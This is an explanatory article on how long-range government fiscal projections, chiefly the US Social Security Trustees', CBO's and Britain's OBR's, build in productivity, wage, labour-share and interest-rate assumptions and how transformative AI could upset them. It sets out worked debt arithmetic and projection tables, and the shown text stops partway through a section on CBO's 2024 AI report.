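# How long-range government fiscal projections could account for transformative AI

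## What long-range fiscal projections are and how growth enters them

A long-range fiscal projection is a calculation of a government's revenue, spending and debt over several decades, usually 30 to 75 years, under stated assumptions about policy and the economy. Agencies look that far ahead because the pressures that worry them most, an ageing population and rising health costs, build up slowly, and because closing a gap between taxes and spending requires much smaller changes to either if governments act early.

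Several US federal bodies publish long-range fiscal projections. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for Congress, publishes ten-year projections and, once a year, a longer set, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The National Taxpayers Union, a low-tax campaign group, notes in *CBO's Long-Term Outlook Underscores the Need for Immediate Fiscal Reform* that Congress uses the ten-year numbers as the official benchmark for costing bills. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, publishes its own simulation to 2056 in *The Nation's Fiscal Health* (2026), mainly to press for a strategy on debt. The trustees of Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme, look 75 years ahead, which they write in the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) is long enough to cover the remaining lifetime of virtually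 everyone now in the programme. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent official forecaster, has a legal duty to report on whether the public finances are sustainable, and its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) covers the next 50 years.

These projections show what would happen if certain assumptions held, whereas a forecast says what will probably happen. The most important assumption is usually that governments leave policy unchanged. CBO (2026) describes its baseline, or main projection, as the budget and economy that would follow if tax and spending laws generally stayed as they are. In Britain, OBR forecasts up to 2030-31 and projects from there. In its baseline, public debt rises from about 95 percent of GDP to about 300 percent by 2075-76, though OBR is nearly certain that some government would step in before debt reached that level. Josephs and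 Miles (2026) wrote "Not forecasts" twice in their launch slides, *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report*. The European Commission has similarly warned that its own no-policy-change baseline "should not be regarded as the most likely scenario", as the Polish outlet XYZ quotes in *Projection without adjustment*.

An agency has a good reason to hold policy fixed, because the projection is meant to test whether that policy can last. It has no comparable reason to use productivity or employment figures it does not believe, and agencies generally don't. The Social Security Trustees, for example, label their central assumptions "best estimate". An agency that leaves a plausible AI effect out of its growth assumption therefore can't justify the omission by calling the result a projection.

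Agencies also publish scenarios other than the baseline. A scenario is an internally consistent set of assumptions and the fiscal result that follows from them, usually with no probability attached.

### Building GDP from its parts

The calculation starts with people. An agency takes a population projection by age, estimates how many adults at each age will be in work or looking for it (the participation rate), takes off the unemployed, multiplies by average hours, and multiplies again by output per hour, which economists call labour productivity:

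GDP = adult population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate) × hours per worker × output per hour

The Social Security Trustees use a shorter version, in which real GDP equals productivity times average weekly employment times weekly hours times 52. For small changes, GDP growth is the sum of the growth rates of these factors. If total hours worked are flat and output per hour rises by 1.5 percent, GDP rises by 1.5 percent.

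Most of these terms barely change over the projection. The OBR holds unemployment at just over 4 percent and the working week at about 32 hours for half a century. Participation does change, because the OBR models each generation as it enters and leaves the labour market, but the model doesn't explicitly include the effect of wages on labour supply. The British population is also almost constant, so nearly all the projected growth comes from the last term, output per hour.

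That last term has two sources. Workers produce more per hour if they have more equipment, software and infrastructure to work with, which is capital deepening. They also produce more if they and their employers use the same labour and capital better, and economists call that part total factor productivity, or TFP. In OBR's model the split comes from a standard production function:

Y = A × K<sub>M</sub><sup>α</sup> × K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup> × L<sup>1−α−β</sup>

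Here Y is potential output, A is TFP, K<sub>M</sub> is private capital, K<sub>G</sub> is public capital and L is total hours worked. OBR sets the exponent on hours at two-thirds, the one on public capital at a tenth, and the one on private capital at what remains, about 0.23. Dividing both sides by hours and taking growth rates gives:

growth of output per hour = TFP growth + 0.23 × growth of private capital per hour + 0.10 × growth of public capital per hour

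Suppose TFP grows by 1 percent a year and both kinds of capital per hour grow by 1.5 percent. Capital deepening then adds about half a percentage point, so output per hour grows by 1.5 percent. These rates can persist because capital grows exactly as fast as output. In a model of this kind, an extra percentage point of TFP growth from AI eventually adds about one and a half points to productivity growth, once firms and governments have invested to match.

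The model cannot produce an extra percentage point of growth by itself, because the OBR sets TFP growth by assumption. If AI sped up research, and faster research raised TFP growth, the OBR would have to change that assumption.

### Compounding and the debt equation

Small differences in annual growth, hard to see in any one year, compound into large differences over 50 years. If output per hour grows by 1.0 percent a year, it rises by 64 percent over that period. At 1.5 percent a year, it rises by 111 percent and ends about 28 percent higher than in the slower case.

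A bigger economy does not by itself mean a lower debt ratio, though. To see what growth does to debt, start with a government that owes some amount today. Next year it owes that amount plus interest, plus its primary deficit, which is spending other than interest minus revenue. (The primary balance is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that a surplus is positive.) Meanwhile GDP has grown. Dividing one by the other gives the standard debt equation, which *The macroeconomic drivers of fiscal sustainability* (2025) sets out in terms of the primary balance:

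next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

Suppose government debt is 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate on it (r) is 4 percent and GDP growth (g) is 3.5 percent, both in cash terms, and the primary deficit is 2 percent of next year's GDP. Next year, the existing debt plus interest will be 100 × 1.04 / 1.035, or about 100.5 percent of GDP. Adding the primary deficit brings the total to about 102.5 percent.

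The gap between the interest rate and the growth rate, r minus g, determines whether old debt grows or shrinks relative to the economy when the primary budget balances. If growth exceeds the interest rate, a government can run a modest primary deficit every year and its debt ratio can still fall. The rates in the example are close to the ones the OBR uses for the long run, which have a gap of about half a percentage point. That is near the top of the range the OBR gives for the peacetime average, but the gap has varied widely around that average. In Britain it reached 10 points in the early 1930s and fell below minus 10 in the mid-1970s.

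If this step is repeated fifty times with a constant primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP, debt that starts at 100 percent of GDP reaches about 240 percent. With the interest rate unchanged, debt reaches 200 percent if growth is half a point faster and about 290 percent if it is half a point slower. But if growth and the interest rate both rise by half a point, debt again reaches about 240 percent, and faster growth has almost no benefit through this channel. A projection that AI will reduce debt therefore needs an assumption about interest rates as well as growth, unless the gain comes through the primary deficit.

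GAO has worked backwards to estimate how fast the US economy would have to grow for debt to equal 100 percent of GDP in 30 years with no change in policy. Its estimate is 4.7 percent a year after inflation, compared with an average of 2.5 percent over the past 30 years. The method is crude, as GAO acknowledges. It takes the projected debt in dollars as given and calculates the GDP needed to match it, so it ignores the additional tax revenue that such growth would bring. GAO therefore calls the result an upper bound, but it would not be one if faster growth raised spending by more than revenue.

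Debt ratios half a century out are not very intuitive, so agencies often convert them into a fiscal gap: the permanent change in the primary balance that would bring debt to a chosen ratio by a chosen year. Rearranged, GAO's formula is:

fiscal gap = (debt today − present value of target debt − present value of projected primary surpluses) / present value of GDP

Present value discounts future amounts at the interest rate on government debt, so they count for less. The size of the gap depends on the debt target and the period. For Britain, the OBR puts the gap at 3.8 percent of GDP if the government acts in 2031-32 and aims for debt of 95 percent of GDP in 2075-76. With a target of 40 percent, the gap is 4.9 percent. For the United States, the Cato Institute's *$88 Trillion Unfunded Entitlement Obligation Washington Keeps Ignoring* cites a gap of 4.7 percent of GDP over 75 years, from the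 federal government's Financial Report.

The OBR calculates that if Britain waited until 2052-53 to act, the gap would grow from 3.8 percent to about 8 percent. A government that delayed that long in the hope of an AI boom, and did not get one, would have to close a gap roughly twice as large.

### What "unchanged policy" means

No government has announced its tax thresholds for 2070, so the agency has to decide what "no new decisions" means over several decades. This convention is its definition of unchanged policy, and it can affect the projection as much as any economic assumption.

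Three projections of US federal debt in 2056 show how much assumptions about taxes and spending matter. CBO follows current law, including its expiry dates, and projects debt of 175 percent of GDP. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, instead assume current policy, extending temporary tax provisions that Congress passed in 2025 and maintaining government services, and project 211 percent. GAO projects 251 percent. It holds discretionary spending, the part that Congress votes on each year, at its 30-year average share of GDP, does the same with total revenue after the first 12 years, and uses a more pessimistic path for health costs. GAO uses CBO's GDP figures, so none of the 76-point gap between their projections comes from different growth assumptions.

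Indexing conventions matter most when growth changes. Suppose a benefit costs 10 percent of GDP today, the number of recipients and total hours worked stay constant, and wages rise in step with output per hour. If the benefit is indexed to prices, its purchasing power stays the same, and its cost falls as a share of GDP as the economy grows. If it is indexed to earnings, its cost grows with the economy and stays at 10 percent of GDP.

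| Productivity growth per year | Output per hour after 50 years (today = 100) | Cost if the benefit follows prices (% of GDP) | Cost if the benefit follows earnings (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 164 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 1.5% | 211 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 3.0% | 438 | 2.3 | 10 |

Doubling growth from 1.5 to 3 percent saves the budget another 2.5 percent of GDP under price indexing and nothing under earnings indexing. But with price indexing and 3 percent growth, the benefit ends up worth less than a quarter of what it is worth today relative to wages. Voters seem unlikely to tolerate that for 50 years, and faster growth would make them even less likely to.

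If tax thresholds rise only with prices while real wages grow, more income falls into the higher bands. OBR estimates that indexing personal tax thresholds to prices for the whole projection period would add 6 percent of GDP to revenue and roughly halve debt in 2075-76, but a full-time worker on the minimum wage would start paying the 40 percent rate in the late 2060s. British law mostly links these thresholds, and most benefits other than the state pension, to prices, but OBR's baseline indexes them to earnings. Its reasoning, which seems sound, is that half a century of price indexing would change the tax and welfare systems too much to count as unchanged policy.

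The OECD's long-term model holds spending outside pensions, health and long-term care constant in real terms per person, rather than as a share of GDP, according to *The fiscal projection framework in long-term scenarios*. Faster growth therefore automatically lowers this spending as a share of GDP. The OBR's higher-productivity scenario shows how much the spending assumption can matter. Debt in 2075-76 is about 120 percent of GDP below the baseline if part of public spending stays at its baseline level in real terms, but the same growth changes debt only slightly if total primary spending keeps its baseline share of GDP.

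### Transformative AI and the four assumptions it could break

Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by multiplying growth rates or replacing most human work. In the long British series that OBR uses, output per hour was roughly flat between 1761 and 1800 and grew by 0.5 percent a year over the next three decades. Its growth reached 1.8 percent a year only between 1860 and 1884. The AI effects that agencies now discuss are much smaller. OBR cites estimates that AI could add from under 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Even the top of that range would raise the growth rate by only about half.

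Productivity growth is the assumption most obviously at risk from transformative AI. Agencies rely on past averages, and the OBR bases even its optimistic and pessimistic scenarios on past periods in Britain. This is sensible for choosing among ordinary futures, but it cannot produce a growth rate that Britain has never had.

Employment is the second. All three of the Social Security Trustees' sets of assumptions have unemployment settling at a fixed rate within ten years, and none has work becoming permanently scarce. If AI instead reduced total hours worked by a tenth over a decade, hours would fall by about 1 percent a year, and output per hour would have to grow about 1 percentage point faster each year to keep GDP on the same path. Even then, the budget could get worse, because fewer people would pay tax on wages and more would claim benefits.

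The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, could also fall. OBR holds income shares fixed for fiscal purposes and assumes that real wages grow in line with productivity. The production function above also implies a fixed labour share, because if employers pay workers what an additional hour produces, labour's share of income equals the exponent on hours, two-thirds, whatever happens to TFP. AI that took over workers' tasks could change that exponent. A lower labour share could reduce revenue because governments tend to tax wages more heavily than profits. GAO reports that payroll taxes bring in about 33 percent of US federal revenue and individual income taxes, which fall largely on wages, about 50 percent. A lower labour share would also change the indexing example, since a benefit that follows earnings keeps pace with GDP only as long as earnings do.

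Interest rates are the hardest of the four to predict. Rapid growth could push them up, as firms borrow to build data centres and households that expect to be richer save less. Growth could also exceed interest rates for a while, which would make r minus g negative and shrink existing debt relative to GDP. Debt projections depend heavily on which happens, yet agencies often leave the question out of their growth scenarios. The OBR's productivity scenarios, for example, hold interest rates at their baseline level and revenue at its baseline share of GDP.

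## US Social Security: a 75-year projection built on historical averages

Social Security pays benefits to about 71 million Americans. Most of its revenue comes from a 12.4 percent tax, shared by employers and employees, on earnings up to a ceiling ($184,500 in 2026). When revenue falls short of benefits, the programme draws on a reserve of government bonds. The Social Security Trustees expect that reserve to run out in 2034. They project a shortfall over 75 years of 4.42 percent of taxable payroll, which is the earnings subject to the tax. Congress could close the shortfall by raising the tax rate by 4.42 percentage points today.

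The projection depends on wages more directly than on GDP. The Trustees first choose a rate of productivity growth, then estimate how much of that growth reaches workers' pay. Their actuaries explain these choices in *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026).

### How 2.00 percent becomes 1.63 percent

The actuaries start with private businesses other than farms, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. Output per hour in these businesses grew by 1.88 percent a year from 1969 to 2019 and by 2.03 percent from 1959 to 2024. The Trustees assume 2.00 percent for the long run and use the same rate for farms, which make up 1 percent of GDP.

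They assume zero productivity growth for government and nonprofit institutions, which make up about 17 percent of GDP, because of an accounting rule. Most of what a public school or a tax office produces has no market price, so US statisticians value it at what it costs to produce. An hour of a given kind of work therefore counts as the same output however much the worker gets done. If AI let a tax office process twice as many returns with the same staff, its measured productivity would not change.

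The remaining 7 percent is almost entirely the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which statisticians include in GDP although nobody works to produce it. The Social Security Administration assumes that this sector keeps pace with the whole economy. The weighted average is then:

(0.76 × 2.00) + (0.07 × 1.63) + (0.17 × 0) = 1.63 percent

The answer appears on both sides because housing takes the economy-wide rate. Solving for it gives 1.52 / 0.93, or 1.63.

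The weights stay fixed, so the calculation assumes that workers do not move between sectors. Excluding past moves makes sense because some historical growth came from people leaving farms, where output per worker is still less than half the average, and too few farm workers remain for that to happen again. The actuaries accept that other shifts will occur but say their direction is hard to predict. AI could cause a large one. If it made business output so cheap that spending moved towards care and public services, and the business share fell from 75 to 65 percent of GDP, the same formula would give 1.4 percent, even with business productivity still growing at 2.00 percent.

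### From productivity to pay

Real earnings do not necessarily grow as fast as output per hour. The Social Security Administration relates the two through four links, shown here with their past values.

| Average change per year (%) | Assumed, 2035–2100 | 1969–2019 | 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| Compensation as a share of GDP | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| Earnings as a share of compensation | −0.09 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
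| Hours worked per week | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| GDP prices relative to consumer prices | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| Real earnings per worker | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Compensation covers wages, the income of the self-employed, and what employers pay for benefits such as health insurance. The earnings link falls because the actuaries expect health premiums to take a growing share of compensation. The price link falls because consumer prices, which determine what wages can buy, rise faster than the prices of everything the economy produces. Most of that gap comes from how statisticians calculate the two price indexes.

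The productivity assumption is almost exactly the historical average, but the earnings assumption is well above it. Much of the difference comes from the second row. Compensation fell as a share of GDP in both past periods, and the Trustees assume that it will stop falling. They believe that labour's and capital's shares of output tend to stabilise in the long run.

The Social Security Trustees project that compensation's share of GDP will rise gradually from an estimated 58.0 percent in 2025 to 61.2 percent by 2035, before becoming constant. The share averaged 62.1 percent from 1969 to 2019. This recovery adds about half a percentage point a year to earnings growth over the decade. It helps explain why the Trustees expect real wages to grow by 1.8 percent a year over the next ten years, up from about 0.9 percent a year over the past 20, a jump that the American Academy of Actuaries (2026)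 points out. The Trustees expect growth of 1.1 percent a year after that.

A return to the average would be normal if a recession had temporarily lowered the labour share. If the decline has a lasting cause, such as automation, the projection assumes that workers will regain their share of income while a more powerful form of automation spreads.

### Who works

The Social Security Trustees project the labour force using a model that divides the population by age, sex, marital status and whether people have children. The model then accounts for disability, education, the level of retirement benefits, the state of the economy and life expectancy. The Trustees assume that people who live longer will work longer, and this adjustment alone makes the labour force 3.0 percent larger in 2100 than it would otherwise be.

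The Trustees project that age-adjusted labor force participation will rise from 68.8 percent in 2024 to 70.2 percent in 2100 for men, and from 58.2 to 60.7 percent for women. The rates differ by less than a percentage point across their three sets of assumptions. None of the factors they list as influencing participation measures employers' future demand for human labor, except to the extent that the state of the economy reflects it.

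The Trustees combine separate unemployment rates for each age and sex group into an overall rate, which settles at 4.5 percent from 2028. This is one percentage point below the 1969 to 2019 average of 5.5 percent, adjusted for age and sex. The Social Security Administration gives two reasons for the lower rate. Before the pandemic, unemployment and labor force participation were both below what past patterns implied, which the Trustees took as a lasting structural change. Employers will also have fewer workers to choose from as the baby-boom generation retires. Other forecasters expect even lower unemployment. Moody's Analytics, for example, projected an average of 3.9 percent for 2037 to 2056.

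The Trustees depart from historical averages when they think conditions have changed. In this case, they expect a labor shortage rather than a lack of jobs.

### Three alternatives, all close together

Besides the intermediate assumptions, the Social Security Trustees publish a low-cost set, which is better for the programme's finances, and a high-cost set, which is worse. Both differ from the intermediate set in their population assumptions as well as their economic ones.

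| Long-run assumption or result | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth (% a year) | 1.93 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| Real wage growth (% a year) | 1.74 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Unemployment (%) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Compensation as a share of GDP, from 2035 (%) | 62.0 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Real interest rate (%) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Real GDP growth after 2035 (% a year) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
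| Year the combined reserve runs out | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 |

The Social Security Administration expects sustained growth to raise the demand for investment, so interest rates rise with growth in its projection, unlike in the OBR's productivity scenarios. Higher rates help Social Security while its reserve lasts, because the programme lends that reserve to the government.

The productivity range is only 0.6 percentage points wide. Over the 65 years from 2035, output per hour grows 3.5-fold in the low-cost case, 2.9-fold in the intermediate case and 2.4-fold in the high-cost case. A range for a 65-year average should be narrower than the range of individual decades, since good and bad periods partly cancel out, but this one is narrow even allowing for that. The actuaries' figures for successive periods imply that productivity grew by an average of about 1.95 percent a year from 1948 to 2024,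 slightly faster than in the low-cost case. The actuaries give less weight to the earliest years, with some justification, because the data are poorer and workers were still leaving farms.

The low-cost rate is 0.3 points above the intermediate one. Britain's OBR cites estimates of AI's effect that go up to 0.8 points. An effect that large would fall outside the range if it lasted and came on top of the intermediate rate. The labour share barely varies. Even in the high-cost case, compensation recovers from its 2025 level to 60.5 percent of GDP and stays there.

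The range between the low-cost and high-cost alternatives looks wider when all their assumptions are combined. *Social Security Actuarial Status* (Social Security Administration, 2026) reports that the two paths for annual costs roughly match the range containing 95 percent of outcomes in the actuaries' stochastic simulations.

### AI as a reason to expect average growth

The Social Security Administration's actuaries do consider AI in their discussion of productivity, where they set out two opposing views. The economist Robert Gordon argues that nothing invented since the 1970s has matched electricity or the internal combustion engine, and he expects slow growth to continue. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors see AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most industries and leads to further inventions. They argue that recent slow growth is a poor predictor of future growth,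 because firms spend years investing and reorganising before the gains appear.

The actuaries see an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, but no consensus on how large its effect will be or how long that effect will last. They conclude that if AI raises productivity for a time, it will help lift growth from its recent slow pace to the long-run average that the Trustees already assume.

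By this reasoning, a moderate AI boom would not change the projection. Productivity grew by 1.36 percent a year from 2005 to 2024, so AI could add almost 0.3 percentage points without taking growth above the 1.63 percent that the Social Security Trustees assume. But the argument depends on which years count as "recent". The Trustees estimate that productivity grew by 1.80 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, which is already above their assumed rate. The pandemic distorted those years, so they are weak evidence of a new trend, but they do make it harder to argue that the economy needs AI just to return to average growth.

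The case for using a long average is still fairly strong. Productivity growth has come in phases that lasted a decade or more: 2.78 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.28 percent from 1973 to 1995, 2.48 percent from 1995 to 2005, and slower growth since then. Projecting the current phase's rate forward for 75 years would have been badly wrong each time. The Social Security Administration also considers future innovation "extremely difficult to foresee", and prefers to start from the long-run trend and adjust it for changes it can foresee, such as slower growth in education. The average includes the arrival of computers and the internet, so using it assumes some technological progress.

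Some outside forecasts of productivity growth are higher than the Trustees' assumptions, and others are lower. For business productivity after 2035, the Trustees assume 2.00 percent growth, while S&P Global projected 2.04 percent and Moody's 2.13 percent. For the whole economy, CBO's 2025 outlook projected 1.32 percent, well below the Trustees' 1.63 percent.

All this supports 1.63 percent as a central estimate but gives much less support to the narrow range around it. If nobody knows how large AI's effect will be, the natural response is to widen that range, even if the central estimate stays the same.

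### Munnell's objection

Critics of the 2026 assumptions have mostly worried that they are too optimistic. The Trustees left the long-run productivity growth rate unchanged but raised average growth for 2025 to 2035 by 0.05 percentage points, to 1.62 percent. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, a brief for the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, finds the increase unpersuasive. She notes that the Trustees raised the number even though the actuaries, in their write-up, were neutral about whether productivity will speed up and considered it too early to know what AI will do. CBO projects about 1.3 percent over a similar period.

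That year, lower fertility, lower immigration, a tax cut and some smaller changes worsened the 75-year balance by 0.81 percent of payroll. Better near-term growth in productivity and earnings improved it by 0.10 percent, and higher assumed death rates improved it by another 0.09 percent. Munnell argues that these two improvements hide part of the deterioration and could leave Congress with too small a target for closing the shortfall.

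Her complaint about the missing explanation seems fair, though productivity growth of 1.62 percent is not especially high after six years at about 1.80. The Social Security Trustees also raised their projection of real earnings growth over the same decade by 0.28 percentage points a year, more than five times the change in productivity growth. Most of that increase must come from other links between output and earnings, including the assumed recovery in the labour share, which deserves at least as much scrutiny as the productivity figure.

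### Why faster wage growth helps the fund

Social Security benefits are tied to average wages until a worker retires, and only to consumer prices after that. When a worker becomes eligible, the programme scales up most past earnings by the growth in average wages since the worker earned them, then averages them. The benefit is 90 percent of the first slice of that monthly average, 32 percent of the next and 15 percent of the rest. According to the Social Security Trustees, the boundaries between the slices also rise with average wages, as does the ceiling on taxable earnings. Starting benefits for new retirees therefore keep up with the pay of people still working.

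Suppose two people with similar careers retire 20 years apart. If real wages grow by 1.14 percent a year, the later retiree starts on a benefit about 25 percent higher in real terms. The earlier retiree's benefit has only kept up with prices, so it is now about 80 percent of the later retiree's. With wage growth of 1.74 percent, it would be 71 percent, and with 3 percent growth, 55 percent. Tax revenue, however, grows with wages. Faster wage growth therefore helps the program's finances, because at any moment most beneficiaries retired some time ago, when wages were lower.

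The Social Security Administration calculates how much this matters by changing wage growth and leaving everything else at the intermediate assumptions.

| Real wage growth, 2035–2100 (% a year) | 75-year balance (% of payroll) | Balance in 2100 (% of payroll) | Year the reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | −5.61 | −8.94 | 2034 |
| 1.14 | −4.42 | −6.57 | 2034 |
| 1.74 | −3.27 | −4.55 | 2035 |

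Each additional 0.1 percentage point of wage growth improves the 75-year balance by about 0.19 percent of payroll. If that ratio held well beyond the table's range, closing the gap would take about 2.3 points of extra growth, which means real wages would have to rise roughly 3.5 percent a year for 75 years. The required growth is probably a little higher, because the second increase in wage growth in the table improves the balance slightly less than the first.

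Timing is a bigger problem, because even with faster wage growth the reserve would run out only a year later, in 2035 instead of 2034. If an AI boom began in the late 2030s, Congress would already have either found more money or let benefits fall to about 83 percent of the scheduled level.

### What a falling labour share would do

These gains require productivity to reach wages. For the payroll tax, the calculation is:

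payroll tax revenue = 12.4 percent × GDP × taxable payroll as a share of GDP

The Social Security Administration projects that taxable payroll will rise from 34.3 percent of GDP in 2025 to 36.2 percent in 2035, before gradually falling to 33.4 percent by 2100, mostly because wages become a smaller part of compensation. Multiplying by the tax rate gives revenue of about 4.3 percent of GDP in 2025, 4.5 percent in 2035 and 4.1 percent in 2100.

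If compensation stayed at 58.0 percent of GDP instead of recovering, and nothing else changed, taxable payroll in 2035 would be about 34.3 percent of GDP, and the programme would lose about $107 billion that year. If compensation did recover by 2035 but then shrank relative to GDP at the 1999–2024 rate, it would fall to about 49 percent of GDP by 2100. Real earnings would grow by about 0.8 percent a year, and the sensitivity figures above suggest that the 75-year deficit would rise from 4.42 to roughly 5.1 percent of payroll.

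AI could bring about a similar fall much sooner. If compensation dropped to 50 percent of GDP by 2050 and GDP itself followed the Trustees' path, payroll tax revenue that year would be about 3.6 percent of GDP instead of 4.4 percent. The programme's shortfall in 2050 would grow from the Trustees' 1.3 percent of GDP to about 2.1 percent before any change in benefits. For faster growth to make up the lost revenue, GDP in 2050 would have to be about 22 percent larger than the Trustees project, which would take about 0.8 percentage points of additional growth every year from 2025. That is the top of the range of AI effects that the OBR cites.

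Benefits would adjust slowly. If the labour share fell because everyone's pay lagged behind output, average wages would be lower than projected, and so would the initial benefits of each new group of retirees. People who had already retired would keep their existing benefits, so it would take two or three decades for costs to come down and for retirees to share the workers' loss.

Job losses could be worse for the fund than low pay. The wage index averages only people who have wages, so someone who loses a job drops out of it. If AI mainly eliminated low-paid jobs, the index could rise while total payroll shrank, which would raise new benefits and reduce revenue. The Social Security Administration notes that average earnings similarly rose above trend in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic's job losses were mainly in low-wage sectors. That effect had largely reversed by 2022.

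Revenue would also fall if AI concentrated pay among high earners, because earnings above the ceiling are exempt from payroll tax. According to the Social Security Administration, the taxable share of earnings fell from 89.6 percent in 1983 to 82.6 percent in 2000 as high earners' pay grew faster than other workers'. Another fall of that size would cut taxable payroll by about 8 percent. The Trustees assume that the share will stay close to 82.5 percent, and even in their high-cost case they assume 81.0 percent.

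Under current law, income that shifts from wages to profits is no longer subject to payroll tax. Congress could respond by taxing income from capital. The actuaries have costed a bill from Democratic congressman John Larson that includes a 12.4 percent tax on investment income above $400,000.

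## The US Congressional Budget Office: a small AI effect inside the baseline

The Social Security Trustees treat AI as one reason to expect average productivity growth. CBO estimates AI's effect separately, adding 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. That is too small to change the debt outlook much. Some economists think the estimate is far too low, while others object that CBO is counting gains before there is evidence for them.

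### How CBO projects growth

*CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) describes the agency's two models. One estimates potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce. The other estimates actual output, which can differ from potential for a few years during a recession or a boom. Potential output matters far more over 30 years. CBO calculates it with a Solow-type growth model, which resembles the OBR's production function and also takes TFP growth as an assumption.

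CBO expects the labour force to grow slowly. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the participation rate will fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 because the make-up of the population is changing. CBO expects unemployment to peak at 4.6 percent in 2026 and return to a normal rate of 4.2 percent in 2032. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO projects average population growth of 0.3 percent a year over the decade, half the rate it projected a year earlier.

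CBO expects business investment to grow faster than potential output throughout the decade, but federal borrowing pushes up interest rates and displaces some private investment. In Betz's example, an additional $500 billion of infrastructure spending would raise GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if the government paid for it by cutting other spending, but by only 0.05 percent if it borrowed the money.

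CBO starts its projection of long-run TFP growth with a weighted average of the past 25 years, then adjusts it for anything that differs significantly from that period. The adjustments can be detailed. For the House version of the 2025 tax and spending law, CBO counted tax incentives for research, and even auctions of radio spectrum, as raising TFP. It counted the immigration provisions as lowering TFP, because fewer people would work in science and engineering.

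AI is hard to account for with this method because the average for the past 25 years already includes growth from the spread of broadband, smartphones and cloud computing. If AI only replaces those technologies as a source of growth, CBO should add nothing. It should make an adjustment only to the extent that AI contributes more than they did.

CBO expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade because it projects higher federal debt and faster productivity growth. In January, CBO (2026) projected that the yield on ten-year government bonds would rise from 4.1 percent at the end of 2025 to 4.3 percent at the end of 2028. The Trump administration, by contrast, has used the prospect of an AI productivity boom to argue for lower rates (Kitco, *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says*, 2026).

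### The 2026 baseline

The ten-year figures below come from CBO. The revenue, deficit and debt figures for 2056 come from a summary by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, and spending in that year is the sum of revenue and the deficit.

| Percent of GDP | 2026 | 2036 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.5 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Spending, including interest | 23.3 | 24.4 | 27.9 |
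| Deficit | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Federal debt held by the public | 101 | 120 | 175 |

Rising interest payments explain the widening deficit over the first decade. Net interest rises from about 3.2 percent of GDP in 2026 to 4.6 percent in 2036, while the primary deficit shrinks from 2.6 to 2.1 percent. The primary deficit would grow if Congress didn't restrain discretionary spending, which CBO projects will fall from 5.9 to 4.8 percent of GDP. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, gives several reasons to doubt that discretionary spending will fall as projected.

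Economic growth averages 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, well below the 3.0 percent that the administration expects.

### What 0.1 percentage points means

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026) gives the most precise account of CBO's assumption. CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy, over the coming decade. It has published no figure for AI's effect in later years. CBO projects that TFP growth in the sector will average 1.1 percent a year over the full 30 years, including any effect from AI.

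After ten years, TFP in these businesses is about 1 percent higher than it would be without AI. Since they produce three-quarters of GDP, this directly raises GDP by about 0.75 percent. CBO estimates that AI will raise output by 1 percent in 2036, and most of the additional increase probably comes from firms investing more when capital becomes more productive.

One percent of GDP in 2036 is about $460 billion. At the projected average tax rate of 17.8 percent, that amount would bring in roughly $80 billion of revenue that year, compared with a deficit of $3.1 trillion.

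The missing figure for the years after 2036 matters more, because those years make up two-thirds of a 30-year projection. If AI stopped contributing to growth in 2036, the economy would keep its 1 percent gain. If the contribution continued at the same rate, GDP would be about 3 percent higher by 2056. If firms spent the first decade learning to use AI, most of the gain could come in the second and third decades. Readers cannot tell from the baseline which of these CBO has assumed.

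CBO's published reasoning concerns the first decade. Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes passages from the February outlook in which CBO expects "the generative AI applications currently in production" to make businesses more efficient and improve how they organise work. CBO expects these effects to be gradual because firms typically take years to build such technologies into their operations. It also sees uncertainty in both directions. AI could speed up the creation of new products and tasks, or it could only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades.

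The words "currently in production" make this a narrow assumption. CBO finished its economic forecast on December 3, 2025, so the description covers the applications firms could use then. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect those applications to have a small effect at first, but a weaker reason to expect a small effect from AI in 2035, when firms will be using systems that did not exist when CBO made its forecast.

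### The budget channels in CBO's 2024 report

CBO had considered a much wider set of possibilities 14 months earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, a report that the House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned. The report discusses growth, employment, wages and the distribution of income, all of which could affect the federal budget. Its analysis is qualitative, and CBO was uncertain even about the direction of the budget effects.

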